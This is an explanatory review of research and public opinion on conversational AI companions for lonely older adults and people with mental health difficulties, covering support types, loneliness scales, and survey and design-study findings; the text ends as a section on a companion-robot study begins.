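# AI conversation for lonely older people and people with mental health difficulties: which support they accept and which they reject

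## What kinds of support can a conversational agent offer, and to whom?

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person in speech or text, such as a voice assistant, chatbot, automated telephone caller or talking robot. Companies and some health and welfare services now offer these agents to older people who live alone and to people with depression, anxiety or other mental health difficulties. The support ranges from medication reminders to what the agents' makers call friendship. Whether any of it helps depends a great deal on what the person lacked beforehand.

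### Loneliness and isolation

The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections people want and the ones they have. Social isolation is an objective lack of connections, whether or not it hurts. A man of 80 who lives alone and sees a neighbour once a fortnight is isolated, but he isn't lonely if he likes living that way. A woman of the same age can be lonely even though she sits down with her son's family every night, if they leave her out of the conversation.

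Perlman and Peplau (1984), in *Loneliness Research*, traced loneliness to this mismatch, which means it can begin when a person's wishes change, even if they have lost no friends. They also reported that old people who had been isolated all their lives were less likely to call themselves lonely than those who had once had more ties. Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, checked how closely loneliness and isolation go together in 2,182 Americans with an average age of 66. Each sign of isolation they tested, such as being unmarried, went with more loneliness, but none alone explained more than 5% of the variation.

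A service that enrols everyone who lives alone will enrol many people who are not lonely. WHO estimates that isolation affects up to one in three older adults, while loneliness affects about one in six people across all ages and is most common among teenagers.

The sociologist Robert Weiss, whose work Perlman and Peplau summarise, distinguished two kinds of loneliness. Emotional loneliness is the absence of an intimate attachment, and social loneliness is the absence of a group to belong to. A new widow with a busy social life may be emotionally lonely without being socially lonely.

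Mental distress and loneliness only partly overlap. Loneliness and depressive symptoms correlated at 0.48 in Hughes and colleagues' sample (0 would mean no relation, 1 a perfect one). Perlman and Peplau pointed out that some lonely people are not depressed and some depressed people are not lonely, and that depression may drive friends away as well as follow from losing them. Offering company therefore makes less sense for a depressed person whose friends still call every week.

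### Kinds of support

In 1981 the sociologist James House divided the help people give one another into four kinds, described in the International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia (2011). Emotional support is empathy, care and trust. Instrumental support is money, time or labour. Informational support is advice that helps solve a problem, and appraisal support is feedback that helps people judge how they are doing.

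*Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis* (Cohen and Wills, 1985), a review of research up to 1983, used a slightly different list. It treated appraisal as a form of information and added companionship, meaning leisure time spent with others. This list suits conversational agents better because their makers sell them largely as company. In plain terms, the four kinds are practical support (help with tasks such as reminders, appointments and chores), informational support, emotional support and companionship.

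Cohen and Wills noted that these kinds of support tend to come together when people provide them. A daughter who drives her father to the clinic, for example, also gives him conversation, a second opinion on what the doctor said and some comfort on the way home. A chatbot can provide some kinds without the others, such as sympathy in the middle of the night but no help with physical tasks like changing a light bulb.

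Cohen and Wills argued that support protects people from stress only if it reasonably matches the need. In their account, stress arises when a situation seems to demand a response that the person doesn't have ready, and support works by supplying what is missing. Company should help someone who has lost a companion, for example, but do little for someone in debt, who needs money. They expected emotional and informational support to be useful more widely, because almost any crisis weakens a person's self-esteem and sense of control. In 1990 Cutrona, a psychologist who worked on the problem with Daniel Russell, proposed a fuller version of this theory, called optimal matching.

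The matching hypothesis is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Goldsmith (2010), in *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support*, observes that studies of help actually given have seldom found consistent protection against stress. Defenders of matching reply that the early studies hid the effect by grouping bereaved, ill and unemployed people together. Some evidence supports them. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* cites a study of cancer patients in which help was more strongly linked to mental health when it was the help the patients wanted. It also cites a study that found benefits only when recipients did not notice they were being helped, which is a difficulty for a conversational agent because its support appears openly on a screen. Matching is best treated as a reasonable guess about where an agent might be useful, to be tested for each use.

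The same guide distinguishes the help people receive from their belief that they would get help if they needed it. The two are only modestly related, and the belief predicts mental health better. An agent can send a user many kind messages without leading them to believe that help would come if they needed it.

### What relationships provide

Weiss came at the subject from the other end and asked what people get out of relationships at all. He listed six "provisions":

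- attachment, or emotional closeness to someone;
- social integration, or belonging among people who share one's interests;
- guidance, or advice from someone trustworthy;
- reassurance of worth, or recognition of one's abilities;
- reliable alliance, or being able to count on people for help;
- opportunity for nurturance, or being needed by someone.

Cutrona and Russell turned the list into a questionnaire, the Social Provisions Scale. One of its statements, which the National Cancer Institute reproduces, is "There are people who depend on me for help".

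Guidance is the easiest of the six for a machine. Reassurance of worth is easy to generate, though praise may count for less when it comes from something that praises everybody. Counting on an agent is a mixed case: it answers at any hour, and it cannot sit in a hospital corridor. Being needed is the hardest, because a chatbot does not fall ill, need collecting from school or forget its keys. (Some companion robots do try to supply it. Hyodol, a South Korean talking doll, plays the part of a grandchild.)

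Research can also easily leave out the feeling of being needed. *Exercise, Mood, Self-Efficacy, and Social Support as Predictors of Depressive Symptoms*, a study of older adults, used a ten-item version of the questionnaire that omits it, on the grounds that nurturance is support people give rather than receive. Yet a widow whose children have left home may be missing exactly that feeling of being needed.

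### The families of agent

Voice assistants answer spoken requests. In *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults* (Wolfe, Oh and colleagues, 2025), 28 Americans aged 65 to 84 asked Amazon's Alexa for a recipe, a trivia game and the news. General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, take on almost any task by text or speech. Companion apps such as Replika simulate a friend or partner. SeniorTalk, a companion app that Wolfe and colleagues describe, lets older people choose the persona they chat with. Companion robots converse through a physical device. ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people, is a frequent example in this field. Mental health chatbots such as Wysa lead users through exercises from psychological therapy. Some agents phone the user, who needs no new device. CareCall, from the South Korean company Naver, rings people who live alone to ask how they are.

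The table marks the main kinds of support each product offers. The marks for ElliQ are based on Wolfe and colleagues' description, and the others are based on each product's purpose. A mark is not evidence that users actually get that support.

| Family | Example | Practical | Informational | Emotional | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | Alexa | yes | yes | – | – |
| General-purpose chatbot | ChatGPT | yes | yes | – | – |
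| Companion app | Replika | – | – | yes | yes |
| Companion robot | ElliQ | yes | – | – | yes |
| Mental health chatbot | Wysa | – | yes | yes | – |
| Telephone caller | CareCall | yes | – | – | yes |

People also use conversational agents outside these purposes. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) asked older residents of Guangzhou which programs they turned to for company. The listed answers were Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi, all general-purpose chatbots.

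### Two scales, and one person's scores

Much of the research on loneliness relies on the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, which researchers usually call UCLA-3. Hughes and colleagues shortened it from the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale for use in telephone surveys. It asks how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9.

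The Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) has six questions, which are reproduced in Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale*. Three ask how many relatives the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. The other three ask the same about friends. Each answer scores 0 for no one, 1 for one person, 2 for two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more, so the total runs from 0 to 30.

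Ruth, an invented example, is an 81-year-old widow. She often lacks companionship (3 points), and some of the time she feels left out (2) and isolated (2), so her UCLA-3 score is 7. She hears from two relatives every month (2), confides in one of them (1) and could call on both for help (2), which makes 5 for family. She keeps in touch with three friends (3), confides in one (1) and could call on two for help (2), which makes 6 for friends and brings her LSNS-6 score to 11.

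Both results are poor. The Americans in Hughes and colleagues' survey averaged 3.89 on UCLA-3, and the older people in Chen and colleagues' Guangzhou sample averaged 5.53. On LSNS-6, a total below 12 indicates a risk of isolation. In *Performance of an Abbreviated Version of the Lubben Social Network Scale*, Lubben, Blozik and colleagues (2006) found that 11% of older people in Solothurn, Switzerland, 15% in London and 20% in Hamburg scored below their cut-off.

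If Ruth's answer on companionship moves from "often" to "some of the time", her loneliness score falls by one point, to 6. In one person, a change this small could reflect chance, a good week or a kind interviewer. The usual threshold for reliable change in one person is 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − α), where SD is the spread of scores and α measures how well the answers to the questions agree. With Hughes and colleagues' figures of 1.34 for SD and 0.72 for α, the threshold is about two points. But an average difference of one point between two large groups is substantial, since it equals three-quarters of the SD in the American sample.

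A point on LSNS-6 is more concrete. If Ruth makes a friend she could call on for help, her score rises from 11 to 12 and she passes the cut-off. Someone who already has five such friends needs four more to gain a point. Chen and colleagues left AI systems out of the count, so Ruth could talk to a chatbot all day and still score 11, while her UCLA-3 score might rise or fall.

### What different studies can show

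Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou in the spring of 2026. Among people with average scores on the LSNS-6 social network scale, those who used AI for company scored 1.2 points lower on the UCLA-3 loneliness scale than those who did not, after adjustment for age, income, health and other circumstances. The gap is large, but a survey taken at one time shows only an association, which has at least two possible explanations. The conversations may have eased loneliness, or people who were less lonely to begin with may have been more willing to try them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that statistical adjustment cannot remove differences in how lonely the two groups were beforehand.

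Following people over time can show whether loneliness fell after a device arrived. *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants* measured older adults' loneliness on days 1 and 28, using an eight-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale whose scores cannot be compared with UCLA-3 scores. The device may not have caused any fall over that month, because people often join a study at a low point and would have felt better anyway, and researchers' visits also provide company. Comparing heavy users with light ones does not solve this problem, because people choose how much they talk.

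In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. With enough people, this spreads factors such as earlier loneliness and helpful relatives about evenly across the groups, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the treatment. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness* draws on such a trial of an internet-based therapy programme, in which some participants had guidance, some had automated messages and some stayed on a waiting list. An agent that helps people more than a waiting list does may still help no more than a weekly call from a volunteer.

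Studies of conversational agents address four questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether people expect an agent to help others, as when a pollster asks a 35-year-old man whether a talking robot would be good for lonely old people. The second is whether people would want one themselves. Ruth, a lonely older woman, might say no. The third is how people use an agent once they have it. If Ruth's daughter buys her one anyway, its log might show that she asks for the weather and a quiz every morning but never mentions her husband. The fourth is whether using it makes people less lonely. Ruth may enjoy the quiz every day and still be as lonely as before.

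## Does the public expect AI conversation to help lonely or distressed people?

People in the United States and the UK are more worried than hopeful about chatbots for loneliness and mental distress. Respondents to worldwide online surveys are much more positive. Just over half find AI companions acceptable for lonely people, and only about one in eight think the risks to a lonely older person outweigh the benefits. Both results can be accurate, because the researchers asked different people different questions.

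### Americans expect more harm than help

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28 on whether AI chatbots "do more to help or hurt people who use them" for support with loneliness, depression and stress. They could choose help, hurt, neither or "not sure". Pew varied whether help or hurt came first so that the order would not bias the results.

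On loneliness, 39% of Americans said chatbots hurt and 19% said they help. On depression, 36% said they hurt and 17% said they help, and on stress the figures were 29% and 22%. Depending on the problem, 27% to 33% were not sure, and 14% to 18% thought chatbots neither help nor hurt. Harm was the most common answer for loneliness and depression, but fewer than half of Americans chose it.

The same people judged all three problems, so their less negative answers about stress must have something to do with stress itself. Perhaps they think of stress as a practical problem that a chatbot can help with, such as an overdue tax return, and of loneliness as a lack of company that it can't relieve. That would fit the matching hypothesis, but Pew did not ask people for their reasons.

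*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) breaks the answers down by age. The table gives its percentages for loneliness. The last column is calculated from those percentages and includes only people who chose "help" or "hurt".

| Age | Hurt | Help | Not sure | Hurt, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49 | 23 | 15 | 68 |
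| 30–49 | 40 | 23 | 25 | 63 |
| 50–64 | 36 | 19 | 29 | 65 |
| 65 and over | 32 | 11 | 40 | 74 |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect harm. Older people are less likely to say "hurt", but also less likely to say "help", because so many of them are unsure (40% on loneliness, 44% on stress and 46% on depression). Among people who do choose "help" or "hurt", the oldest group is at least as negative as the youngest (last column). On loneliness, 74% of the oldest group and 68% of the youngest say "hurt", a difference small enough to be chance. On depression, the figures are 80% and 64%, a difference that is probably too large to be chance.

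Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* reports a YouGov poll that seems to contradict Pew's. It covered nearly 10,000 people in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, Indonesia and Hong Kong. Asked about emotional support, 48% of those aged 18 to 24 thought "AI intimacy companions" would improve human happiness over the next decade, and older people were less hopeful. Young people in Pew's survey were also about twice as likely as the over-65s to expect chatbots to help with loneliness, but they were more likely to expect harm as well. YouGov's category ranged from chatbots to sex dolls, so its figures are weak evidence about conversation in particular.

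Asian Americans were the only ethnic group in Pew's survey who clearly leaned towards expecting help rather than harm. On loneliness, 37% of them expected help and 25% expected harm, compared with 16% and 43% of white Americans. The figures for Asian Americans represent English speakers only. Kikuchi and her co-authors found modest or no differences by gender, education and income.

Pew did not specify what kind of chatbot or whose loneliness it meant, so respondents may have pictured situations as different as a teenager confiding in ChatGPT and a retired man asking it about gardening.

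### In the UK, mental health chatbots worry people more than care robots do

*How do people feel about AI?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute produced with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents between October 25 and November 24, 2024. Respondents rated how beneficial they thought each of eight uses of AI would be and, separately, how much each one concerned them.

Only 36% of respondents saw mental health chatbots as beneficial, and 63% were concerned about them. For robotic care assistants, 55% saw a benefit and 58% were concerned. These machines do physical work in hospitals and nursing homes, such as lifting patients out of bed, and the survey did not present them as company. Respondents viewed general-purpose chatbots most favorably of the three, with 63% seeing a benefit and 47% concerned.

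Because the two ratings were separate, one person could give a high score on both. The care robots' percentages add up to 113, so at least 13% of people must have found the robots both beneficial and worrying. The institute also subtracted each person's level of concern from their level of perceived benefit. The average result was −0.56 for mental health chatbots, −0.07 for care robots and +0.38 for general-purpose chatbots.

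A quarter of people had heard of mental health chatbots, but only 7% had used one. The rest had to judge them from the questionnaire, which described a tool that responds to a user's emotions with support or advice, usually provided by a private company and sometimes for a fee. People who already knew of these chatbots gave them better net scores, even after the institute adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics. Familiarity may make people less wary, but it is just as possible that people who like the idea are quicker to notice the products.

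Respondents then chose as many items as they liked from lists of possible benefits and concerns. The table shows all six listed benefits and the six most common concerns about mental health chatbots.

| Benefit | % | Concern | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster support | 50 | Isolation, by replacing human contact | 68 |
| Useful for some groups, such as people with mobility conditions | 46 | Users may not realise it isn't human | 63 |
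| Feels human, which helps prevent isolation | 33 | Misleading advice that could lead to harm | 62 |
| Saves money on staff | 28 | Users rely on it too heavily | 57 |
| Less likely than professionals to discriminate | 27 | Less accurate at suggesting treatment | 49 |
| More accurate than professionals at suggesting treatment | 7 | Unclear who is responsible for mistakes | 46 |

Fewer respondents were concerned about decisions that are hard to understand (44%), job losses (41%), the security of personal data (39%), unreliability and delays in getting help (37%) and discrimination (12%).

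The main advantages people see in these chatbots are speed and easy access. Hardly anyone expects better treatment advice from them than from a professional. Twice as many people fear that a chatbot will cause isolation as hope that it will prevent it. The 33% who expressed this hope are hard to interpret, because the statement combined two claims, that a chatbot feels like a human and that this helps against isolation. People who thought a chatbot might keep someone company without seeming at all human had no option that matched their view.

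Care robots get better ratings than chatbots, even though more people worry that they would deprive patients of contact with human carers (82%, compared with 68% for chatbots). Many people seem to accept that loss when the machine does useful physical work, which suggests that they value practical help from a machine more than emotional support. But they may simply think that bad advice to a suicidal person is more dangerous than a robot lifting a patient clumsily.

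Respondents were much more positive about general-purpose chatbots, which suggests that people have little against talking to software but object more when its purpose is mental health support. The institute calls this interpretation speculative, because respondents may not have known that the same technology can power both.

### Global Dialogues and the lonely older person

The *Global Dialogues* are online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which people around the world answer and deliberate on questions about AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs them with the discussion platform Remesh and the recruitment company Prolific.

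The first round took place in autumn 2024 with 1,243 people. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister and a senior research fellow at the project, reported that participants were open to AI giving emotional support to vulnerable people and that many saw value in AI keeping older or isolated people company, but gave no percentages. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2024 Annual Report* describes the round as forty questions put to about 1,200 people in 68 countries and eight languages, and gives no findings from it about older people. The round can show little more than that participants were open to the idea, partly because they saw one another's answers and picked out those they agreed with, so a persuasive answer could win people over during the session.

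In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven survey rounds and more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 54% find AI companions acceptable for lonely people. The index does not include the question's wording, so it is unclear whether people had choices besides acceptable and unacceptable.

*People are relying on AI for emotional support*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that one of the 2025 rounds included a question about using AI to help a lonely older person. Of those who answered, 12.6% said the risks generally outweigh the benefits, and nearly a third said it depends entirely on the individual. If each person gave a single answer, more than half said something else, but the project does not report what. The exact wording of this question is also missing. If it did include "to help", it presented AI as a remedy before respondents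 had considered the risks.

People were far more protective of children. In the index, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI and 73.1% supported actively discouraging such attachments, although 80.7% saw AI as a valuable educational tool. The public probably does distinguish between children and older people, but the project's comparison of the fear for children with the 12.6% for older people is a misleading measure of the gap. The question about children was whether people worry, while the one about older people was whether the risks outweigh the benefits. People can worry a good deal about something and still think it worth having on balance, as many of those rating care robots in the UK evidently did. Measuring the gap properly would require asking the same question about a child and about an 80-year-old.

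### What people in 35 countries would use themselves

A survey led by Bournemouth University is often quoted alongside these polls, but its participants said what they would use themselves. The project had no question about lonely or distressed people in general.

In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in July and August 2023. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements about four roles for AI on a four-point scale with no middle option. Averaged across countries, 60.6% would use a chatbot or similar service "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" (range across countries 33.0% to 85.9%), and 75.7% would use an AI companion (50.8% to 89.2%). Fewer would accept an AI teacher for their child (49.8%) or a diagnosis from an AI doctor (45.3%).

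The companion figure is less striking than it looks because the statement described a companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which is mostly practical support. People could agree with it whether they wanted help with shopping lists or somebody to talk to. Yankouskaya and her co-authors acknowledge that the broad wording may have inflated agreement.

They expected loneliness, measured with UCLA-3, to be the main reason for wanting a companion, but lonelier people were less than half a percentage point more likely to agree than less lonely ones. This is also what one would expect if most participants were thinking of an assistant. Trust in online information mattered far more. The predicted share willing to discuss a minor mental health problem with AI was 57% among people with low trust and 77% among those with high trust. This result needs some caution because the paper contradicts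 itself on which end of the trust scale meant trust. Women were less willing than men in all four roles.

Bournemouth University announced that more than four in ten UK adults were happy to use ChatGPT for mental health support, and that three-quarters of people worldwide would use an AI chat tool as a companion and a friend. These claims went further than the survey, whose statements did not mention ChatGPT or friendship and referred only to a "minor" mental health problem. People who would use a chatbot for a minor problem may not want one for a more serious problem.

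The percentages are also uncertain. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second analysis of the same survey, in which 62.5% of people in a group of sub-Saharan African countries would use the companion, against 32.9% in the Nordic countries. But in the first analysis, no country falls below 50.8%. The researchers must have counted or adjusted the answers differently, and the article does not explain how. Both analyses find Arab and South Asian countries more willing than northern European ones, so the ranking of regions looks more reliable than the percentages.

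### Why the answers conflict

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because a person can find a use of AI acceptable and still think it does more to hurt than help. For example, a man whose widowed mother chats to a companion app every evening might think it does her more harm than good, because she has stopped going to the parish lunch, but still find it acceptable because the choice is hers. He would count towards both the 54% in Global Dialogues and the 39% in Pew's survey. One participant in the first round of Global Dialogues took a similar position, disapproving of emotional ties to AI but adding, "I don't think it's fair to restrict it either."

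That explanation does not apply to the 12.6% who think the risks outweigh the benefits for a lonely older person. Their question was also about the balance of good and harm, which makes it much closer to Pew's, but Pew's figure for harm is three times as high.

The answer options could explain much of this. Global Dialogues let people say that it depends on the individual. Pew did not, so respondents who held that view had to pick a side, choose "neither" or say they were not sure. If everyone who said "it depends" in Global Dialogues had instead chosen harm, the 12.6% would have grown to about 45%, which is more than Pew found. They would surely not all have chosen harm, but nobody knows how they would have split.

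People may also have had different users in mind. Kikuchi and her co-authors note that Pew's survey took place during public debate and high-profile cases of people turning to chatbots for social and mental health support. Americans who had just read about such a case might well have been thinking of it when they answered. The Global Dialogues question described an older person who was already lonely. Respondents may have felt that such a person has less to lose than a child who is still learning to make friends, or that the likely alternative is no company at all. This could plausibly explain why people would be more lenient, but none of these surveys tested it.

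The samples differ as well. Pew and the Ada Lovelace Institute used probability samples, in which researchers invite people at random. Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses and interviews some people by telephone (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). This does not guarantee a perfect cross-section, because only 3% of those originally approached took part, counting everyone who declined or dropped out at any stage. Pew weights the answers to match the population. But its method reaches people who would never sign up for online surveys.

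Global Dialogues draws its participants from people who have signed up. In regions where participants are scarce, Prolific gives places to whoever comes first. As a result, the sample seems unusually comfortable with AI. In it, 67% use AI for emotional support at least once a month, whereas only 51% of American adults use a chatbot at all. The Bournemouth survey reached only internet users, and Yankouskaya and her co-authors warn that educated, urban and digitally skilled people are often over-represented in such samples.

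Pew found that young Americans are more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support, and are also the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people. Online panels' favourable views may therefore not be due to their members already using these products.

Country probably matters more than any of this. In the Bournemouth data, countries still differed by almost 30 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for trust, loneliness, anxiety, gender and other personal characteristics. Country also seems to explain much of the gap between the two surveys. Across all 35 countries in the Bournemouth data, 61% would talk to a chatbot about a minor mental health problem, 25 points more than the 36% of UK residents who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that mental health chatbots are beneficial. The Bournemouth figure for the UK alone is 41%, just five points above the Institute's.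 The questions differed, so the close match may be partly luck.

Global Dialogues found even wider differences, with agreement on a question about AI's social impact on personal relationships ranging from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. But each round surveyed about 1,000 people across 70 countries, or about 15 per country, so some of the regional figures may be based on only a few dozen answers.

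The surveys' dates are a further complication, as they range from the summer of 2023 to June 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that concern rose between its 2022–23 and 2024–25 surveys for every use of AI included in both. But the first survey did not ask about mental health chatbots, and Pew has published only one set of answers to its question about loneliness, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether opinion on either subject is becoming more negative.

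Comparisons within a single survey are much more reliable. Americans expect more harm from chatbots used for loneliness than from those used for stress, and people in the UK prefer care robots to mental health chatbots. In each case, the same people answered the same question about both. No such comparison exists for the age of the user. Researchers could make one cheaply by randomly splitting a single random sample and asking one half about "people who are lonely" and the other half about a lonely woman of 80, with the same answer options. If the second half were far more hopeful, the person respondents had in mind would explain much of the gap between 39% and 12.6%.

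## What do older adults say they would accept?

Older people readily say they would use a conversational agent that reminds them of appointments, looks things up or calls for help. They are more doubtful about one that keeps them company, and many who see its value think it would suit someone lonelier or frailer than they are. Most of the evidence comes from one survey of 825 Americans and from interview and design studies with at most a few dozen people each. Those studies help explain people's reasons but are too small to show reliably how common each reason is.

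### Would a talking companion make you less lonely?

Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, surveyed members of an online research panel in Oregon in June 2020. The 825 people in their analysis were aged 25 to 88, with a mean age of 64. Respondents saw a short introduction to robots that hold conversations, with pictures of ElliQ and a similar product. They then answered whether, if they were feeling lonely, an artificial companion that could talk with them would make them feel less lonely. In total, 68.7% answered "definitely no" (25.3%) or "probably no" (43.4%), and 3.2% answered "definitely yes".

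The Oregon panel had no "not sure" option. Many over-65s chose that answer when Pew offered it, so some of the panel's "probably" answers may have come from people with no real opinion. The question also told people to imagine themselves lonely, so those who already had enough company could say no only if they doubted the technology would work.

Older respondents were more doubtful. In the whole sample, 31% said yes, the more hopeful answer. After adjustment for gender, education, health and other characteristics, the odds ratio for saying yes was 0.98 per year of age (margin of error 0.97 to 0.99). At that rate, about 27% of a group ten years older but otherwise alike would say yes, with a range of 25% to 29% based on the ratio's margin of error.

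Even this small difference may not apply to everyone. When Berridge and her co-authors looked at education groups separately, age made a clear difference only among people with a master's degree. For that group, the ratio was 0.96 per year of age, which would lower a starting share of 31% to 23% over a decade. For everyone else it was 0.99, which is too close to 1 to count as an effect in a sample of this size. A single survey also can't show whether a difference comes from growing old or from having grown up before home computers.

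The survey predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and respondents probably knew talking machines mainly as Alexa and Google Home. They were well educated, almost 96% were white, and 84% were highly confident with computers. Berridge and her co-authors suggest that their views may be closer to those of early adopters than to the general public's. If so, fear of technology is unlikely to explain their doubts. The researchers did not look at how lonely respondents were, so we can't tell whether the lonely ones were more hopeful.

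### Being allowed to believe it is human

For a second question, respondents to the Oregon survey imagined that they had dementia and that their main caregiver was letting them believe an artificial companion was a real human. The idea made 69.3% uncomfortable (43.6% very and 25.7% somewhat). Only 8.8% were very comfortable with it.

Women were less comfortable than men (odds ratio 0.68), and people who were highly confident with computers had about twice the odds of giving a more comfortable answer. People who had memory problems, or whose parent had had dementia, answered much like everyone else.

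Some respondents objected to the exercise. One wrote that it was "hard to decide in a vacuum", without knowing how advanced the illness was or whether they could still talk. Another 16 expected that they would have no opinion by then or would not care. The choice is difficult because a healthy person must decide for a later self who may want something else. Many families will face it only when it is too late to ask the person.

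In *MindTalker* (Xygkou, Ang and colleagues, 2024), eight people with early-stage dementia used a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 for a month or longer. They liked its novelty, wanted deeper and more consistent conversation, and thought nothing could replace human company. They also remarked on how artificial it was, so they evidently did not mistake it for a person at that stage of the illness. The Oregon question is about people whose dementia is more advanced.

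Other older people may not be much drawn to a chatbot that seems human either. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* reports that older adults were keener to use Ami Chat, a companion chatbot from Singapore, when their exchanges with it felt close and authentic. Once the researchers controlled for closeness, the more human people thought the chatbot was, the less keen they were to use it.

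### Reminders come first

Wolfe and colleagues gave their 28 interviewees a list of 17 ways a chatbot might help look after them and asked which ones they might adopt. The table sorts 15 of these features by kind of support, a grouping Wolfe and colleagues did not use. It omits two features that fit no single kind.

| Kind of support | Interested in adopting (%) |
|---|---|
| Practical | Appointment reminders 89, emergency help 79, medication reminders 75, health monitoring 75, fall alerts 64, shopping 61, home automation 46, daily routines 39, memory aids 39 |
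| Informational | News, weather and the like 79, health tips 39, dietary help 32 |
| Companionship | Entertainment 61, social connection 61 |
| Emotional | Mental health support 39 |

The most popular features were practical or informational, but not every practical feature was popular. Memory aids, for example, attracted the same level of interest as mental health support. Each person accounts for 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between features are not meaningful. People could also have taken "social connection" to mean either reaching their families or talking to the machine itself.

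Familiarity may explain part of the ranking. Some interviewees already had phone reminders to take a pill or a vitamin, and a familiar tool is easier to accept than one they have to imagine.

The same people said they would like reminders, help with chores and help in caring for others. One woman wanted never to mow her lawn or cook again, but a chatbot cannot do those chores. A man who looked after his mother hoped for a device that would let him check on her and talk to her while he ran errands. Several interviewees saw themselves as caregivers who did not yet need care.

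They also worried that their own minds would decline if they depended on a machine to remember things for them, which is a different concern from emotional dependence. One woman, Gwen, compared memory to a muscle that weakens without use. Others thought relying on such devices was lazy. Reminders, the most popular feature on the list, could therefore also be the one people feel slightly guilty about using.

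Berridge and her co-authors concluded from the written comments in their survey that people preferred robots that do tasks to robots that keep them company. The comments lean that way, but only 15 of the 315 people who left one welcomed help with physical tasks and rejected social interaction. More people wrote about privacy (45), the loss of human contact (32) or preferring a person or a pet (22).

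Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating Elderly Individuals’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Companion Robots*, report from earlier research that older people accept robots for reminders, housework and conversation but are reluctant to let them help with bathing or using the toilet. Because they accept conversation and resist some practical help, the dividing line cannot simply be between practical and emotional support. People may be judging partly by how exposed they would feel. Being undressed by a machine would expose them far more than a reminder to take tablets or a chat about football, and for some people, so would telling it about their grief.

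### What people design when they are free to choose

Design workshops are better than checklists at showing what people would want emotional help to consist of, though they involve very few people. In *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026) worked with three older adults who received care at home and, in separate sessions, six family carers, four of whom also counted themselves as older adults. Between January and April 2024, the two groups invented voice assistants for home care and then criticised them. All the participants already used voice assistants or were interested in using them, so the study left out the people most likely to reject them.

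The older adults' priorities were quick access to information and social and emotional support. For them, support mostly meant reaching other people. One participant imagined lying in bed, not wanting to get up, and telling the assistant to call John. The same participant wondered whether it could find a support group for people who had recently been in car accidents.

The older adults also disagreed about the idea of an artificial companion. One argued that if an "AI girlfriend" could learn what its user wanted, a similar system could learn what a depressed person was going through. Another asked whether AI could really meet anyone's emotional needs and found it frightening when machines pretended to be human. One person also requested a "kill switch" in case an assistant went too far.

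The carers suggested persuasion, a use that the older adults had not raised. One imagined a video in which the actor Harrison Ford told a parent that it was fine to wear incontinence pads. Another carer, also an older adult, was unimpressed and said that "a diaper is a diaper" in old age.

Practical support can be hard to separate from emotional support. One carer, a daughter, described how her mornings with her mother had turned into a list of things her mother needed. She wanted her mother to be able to leave the requests as a recorded message, so that the two of them could say good morning first and she could deal with the list afterwards. This could be classed as a messaging feature, but the daughter wanted it so that she could get back part of her relationship with her mother.

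Company also came up early in the design of MeBo, a voice companion that talks with older people about their memories. In *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind*, Rahman, Nasri and colleagues (2026) showed 11 Americans aged 63 to 78 sketches of a "Memory Box", a tool to prompt and store recollections. Nearly all wanted something warm and attentive, and most wanted it to listen more than it talked. One said it would be "like having a little friend sitting there". Another thought it "almost sad talking to a box" with nobody there to share the memories. The researchers then changed the design from a box to a companion.

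The contrast with Wolfe and colleagues' list is probably largely due to what the researchers showed people. A list of care features prompts practical answers, whereas a storyboard in which someone talks about old photographs makes people think about who is listening. These stated preferences are real, but they depend on the question, so neither study should be read as a fixed ranking of what older people want.

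### Liking it and wanting it

People have a firmer basis for judging a companion after trying it for an hour or a week. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes two groups who tried a talking robot that ran on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Seventeen older Londoners tried it in focus groups, and eight outpatients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems that fall short of dementia) had it at home for a week.

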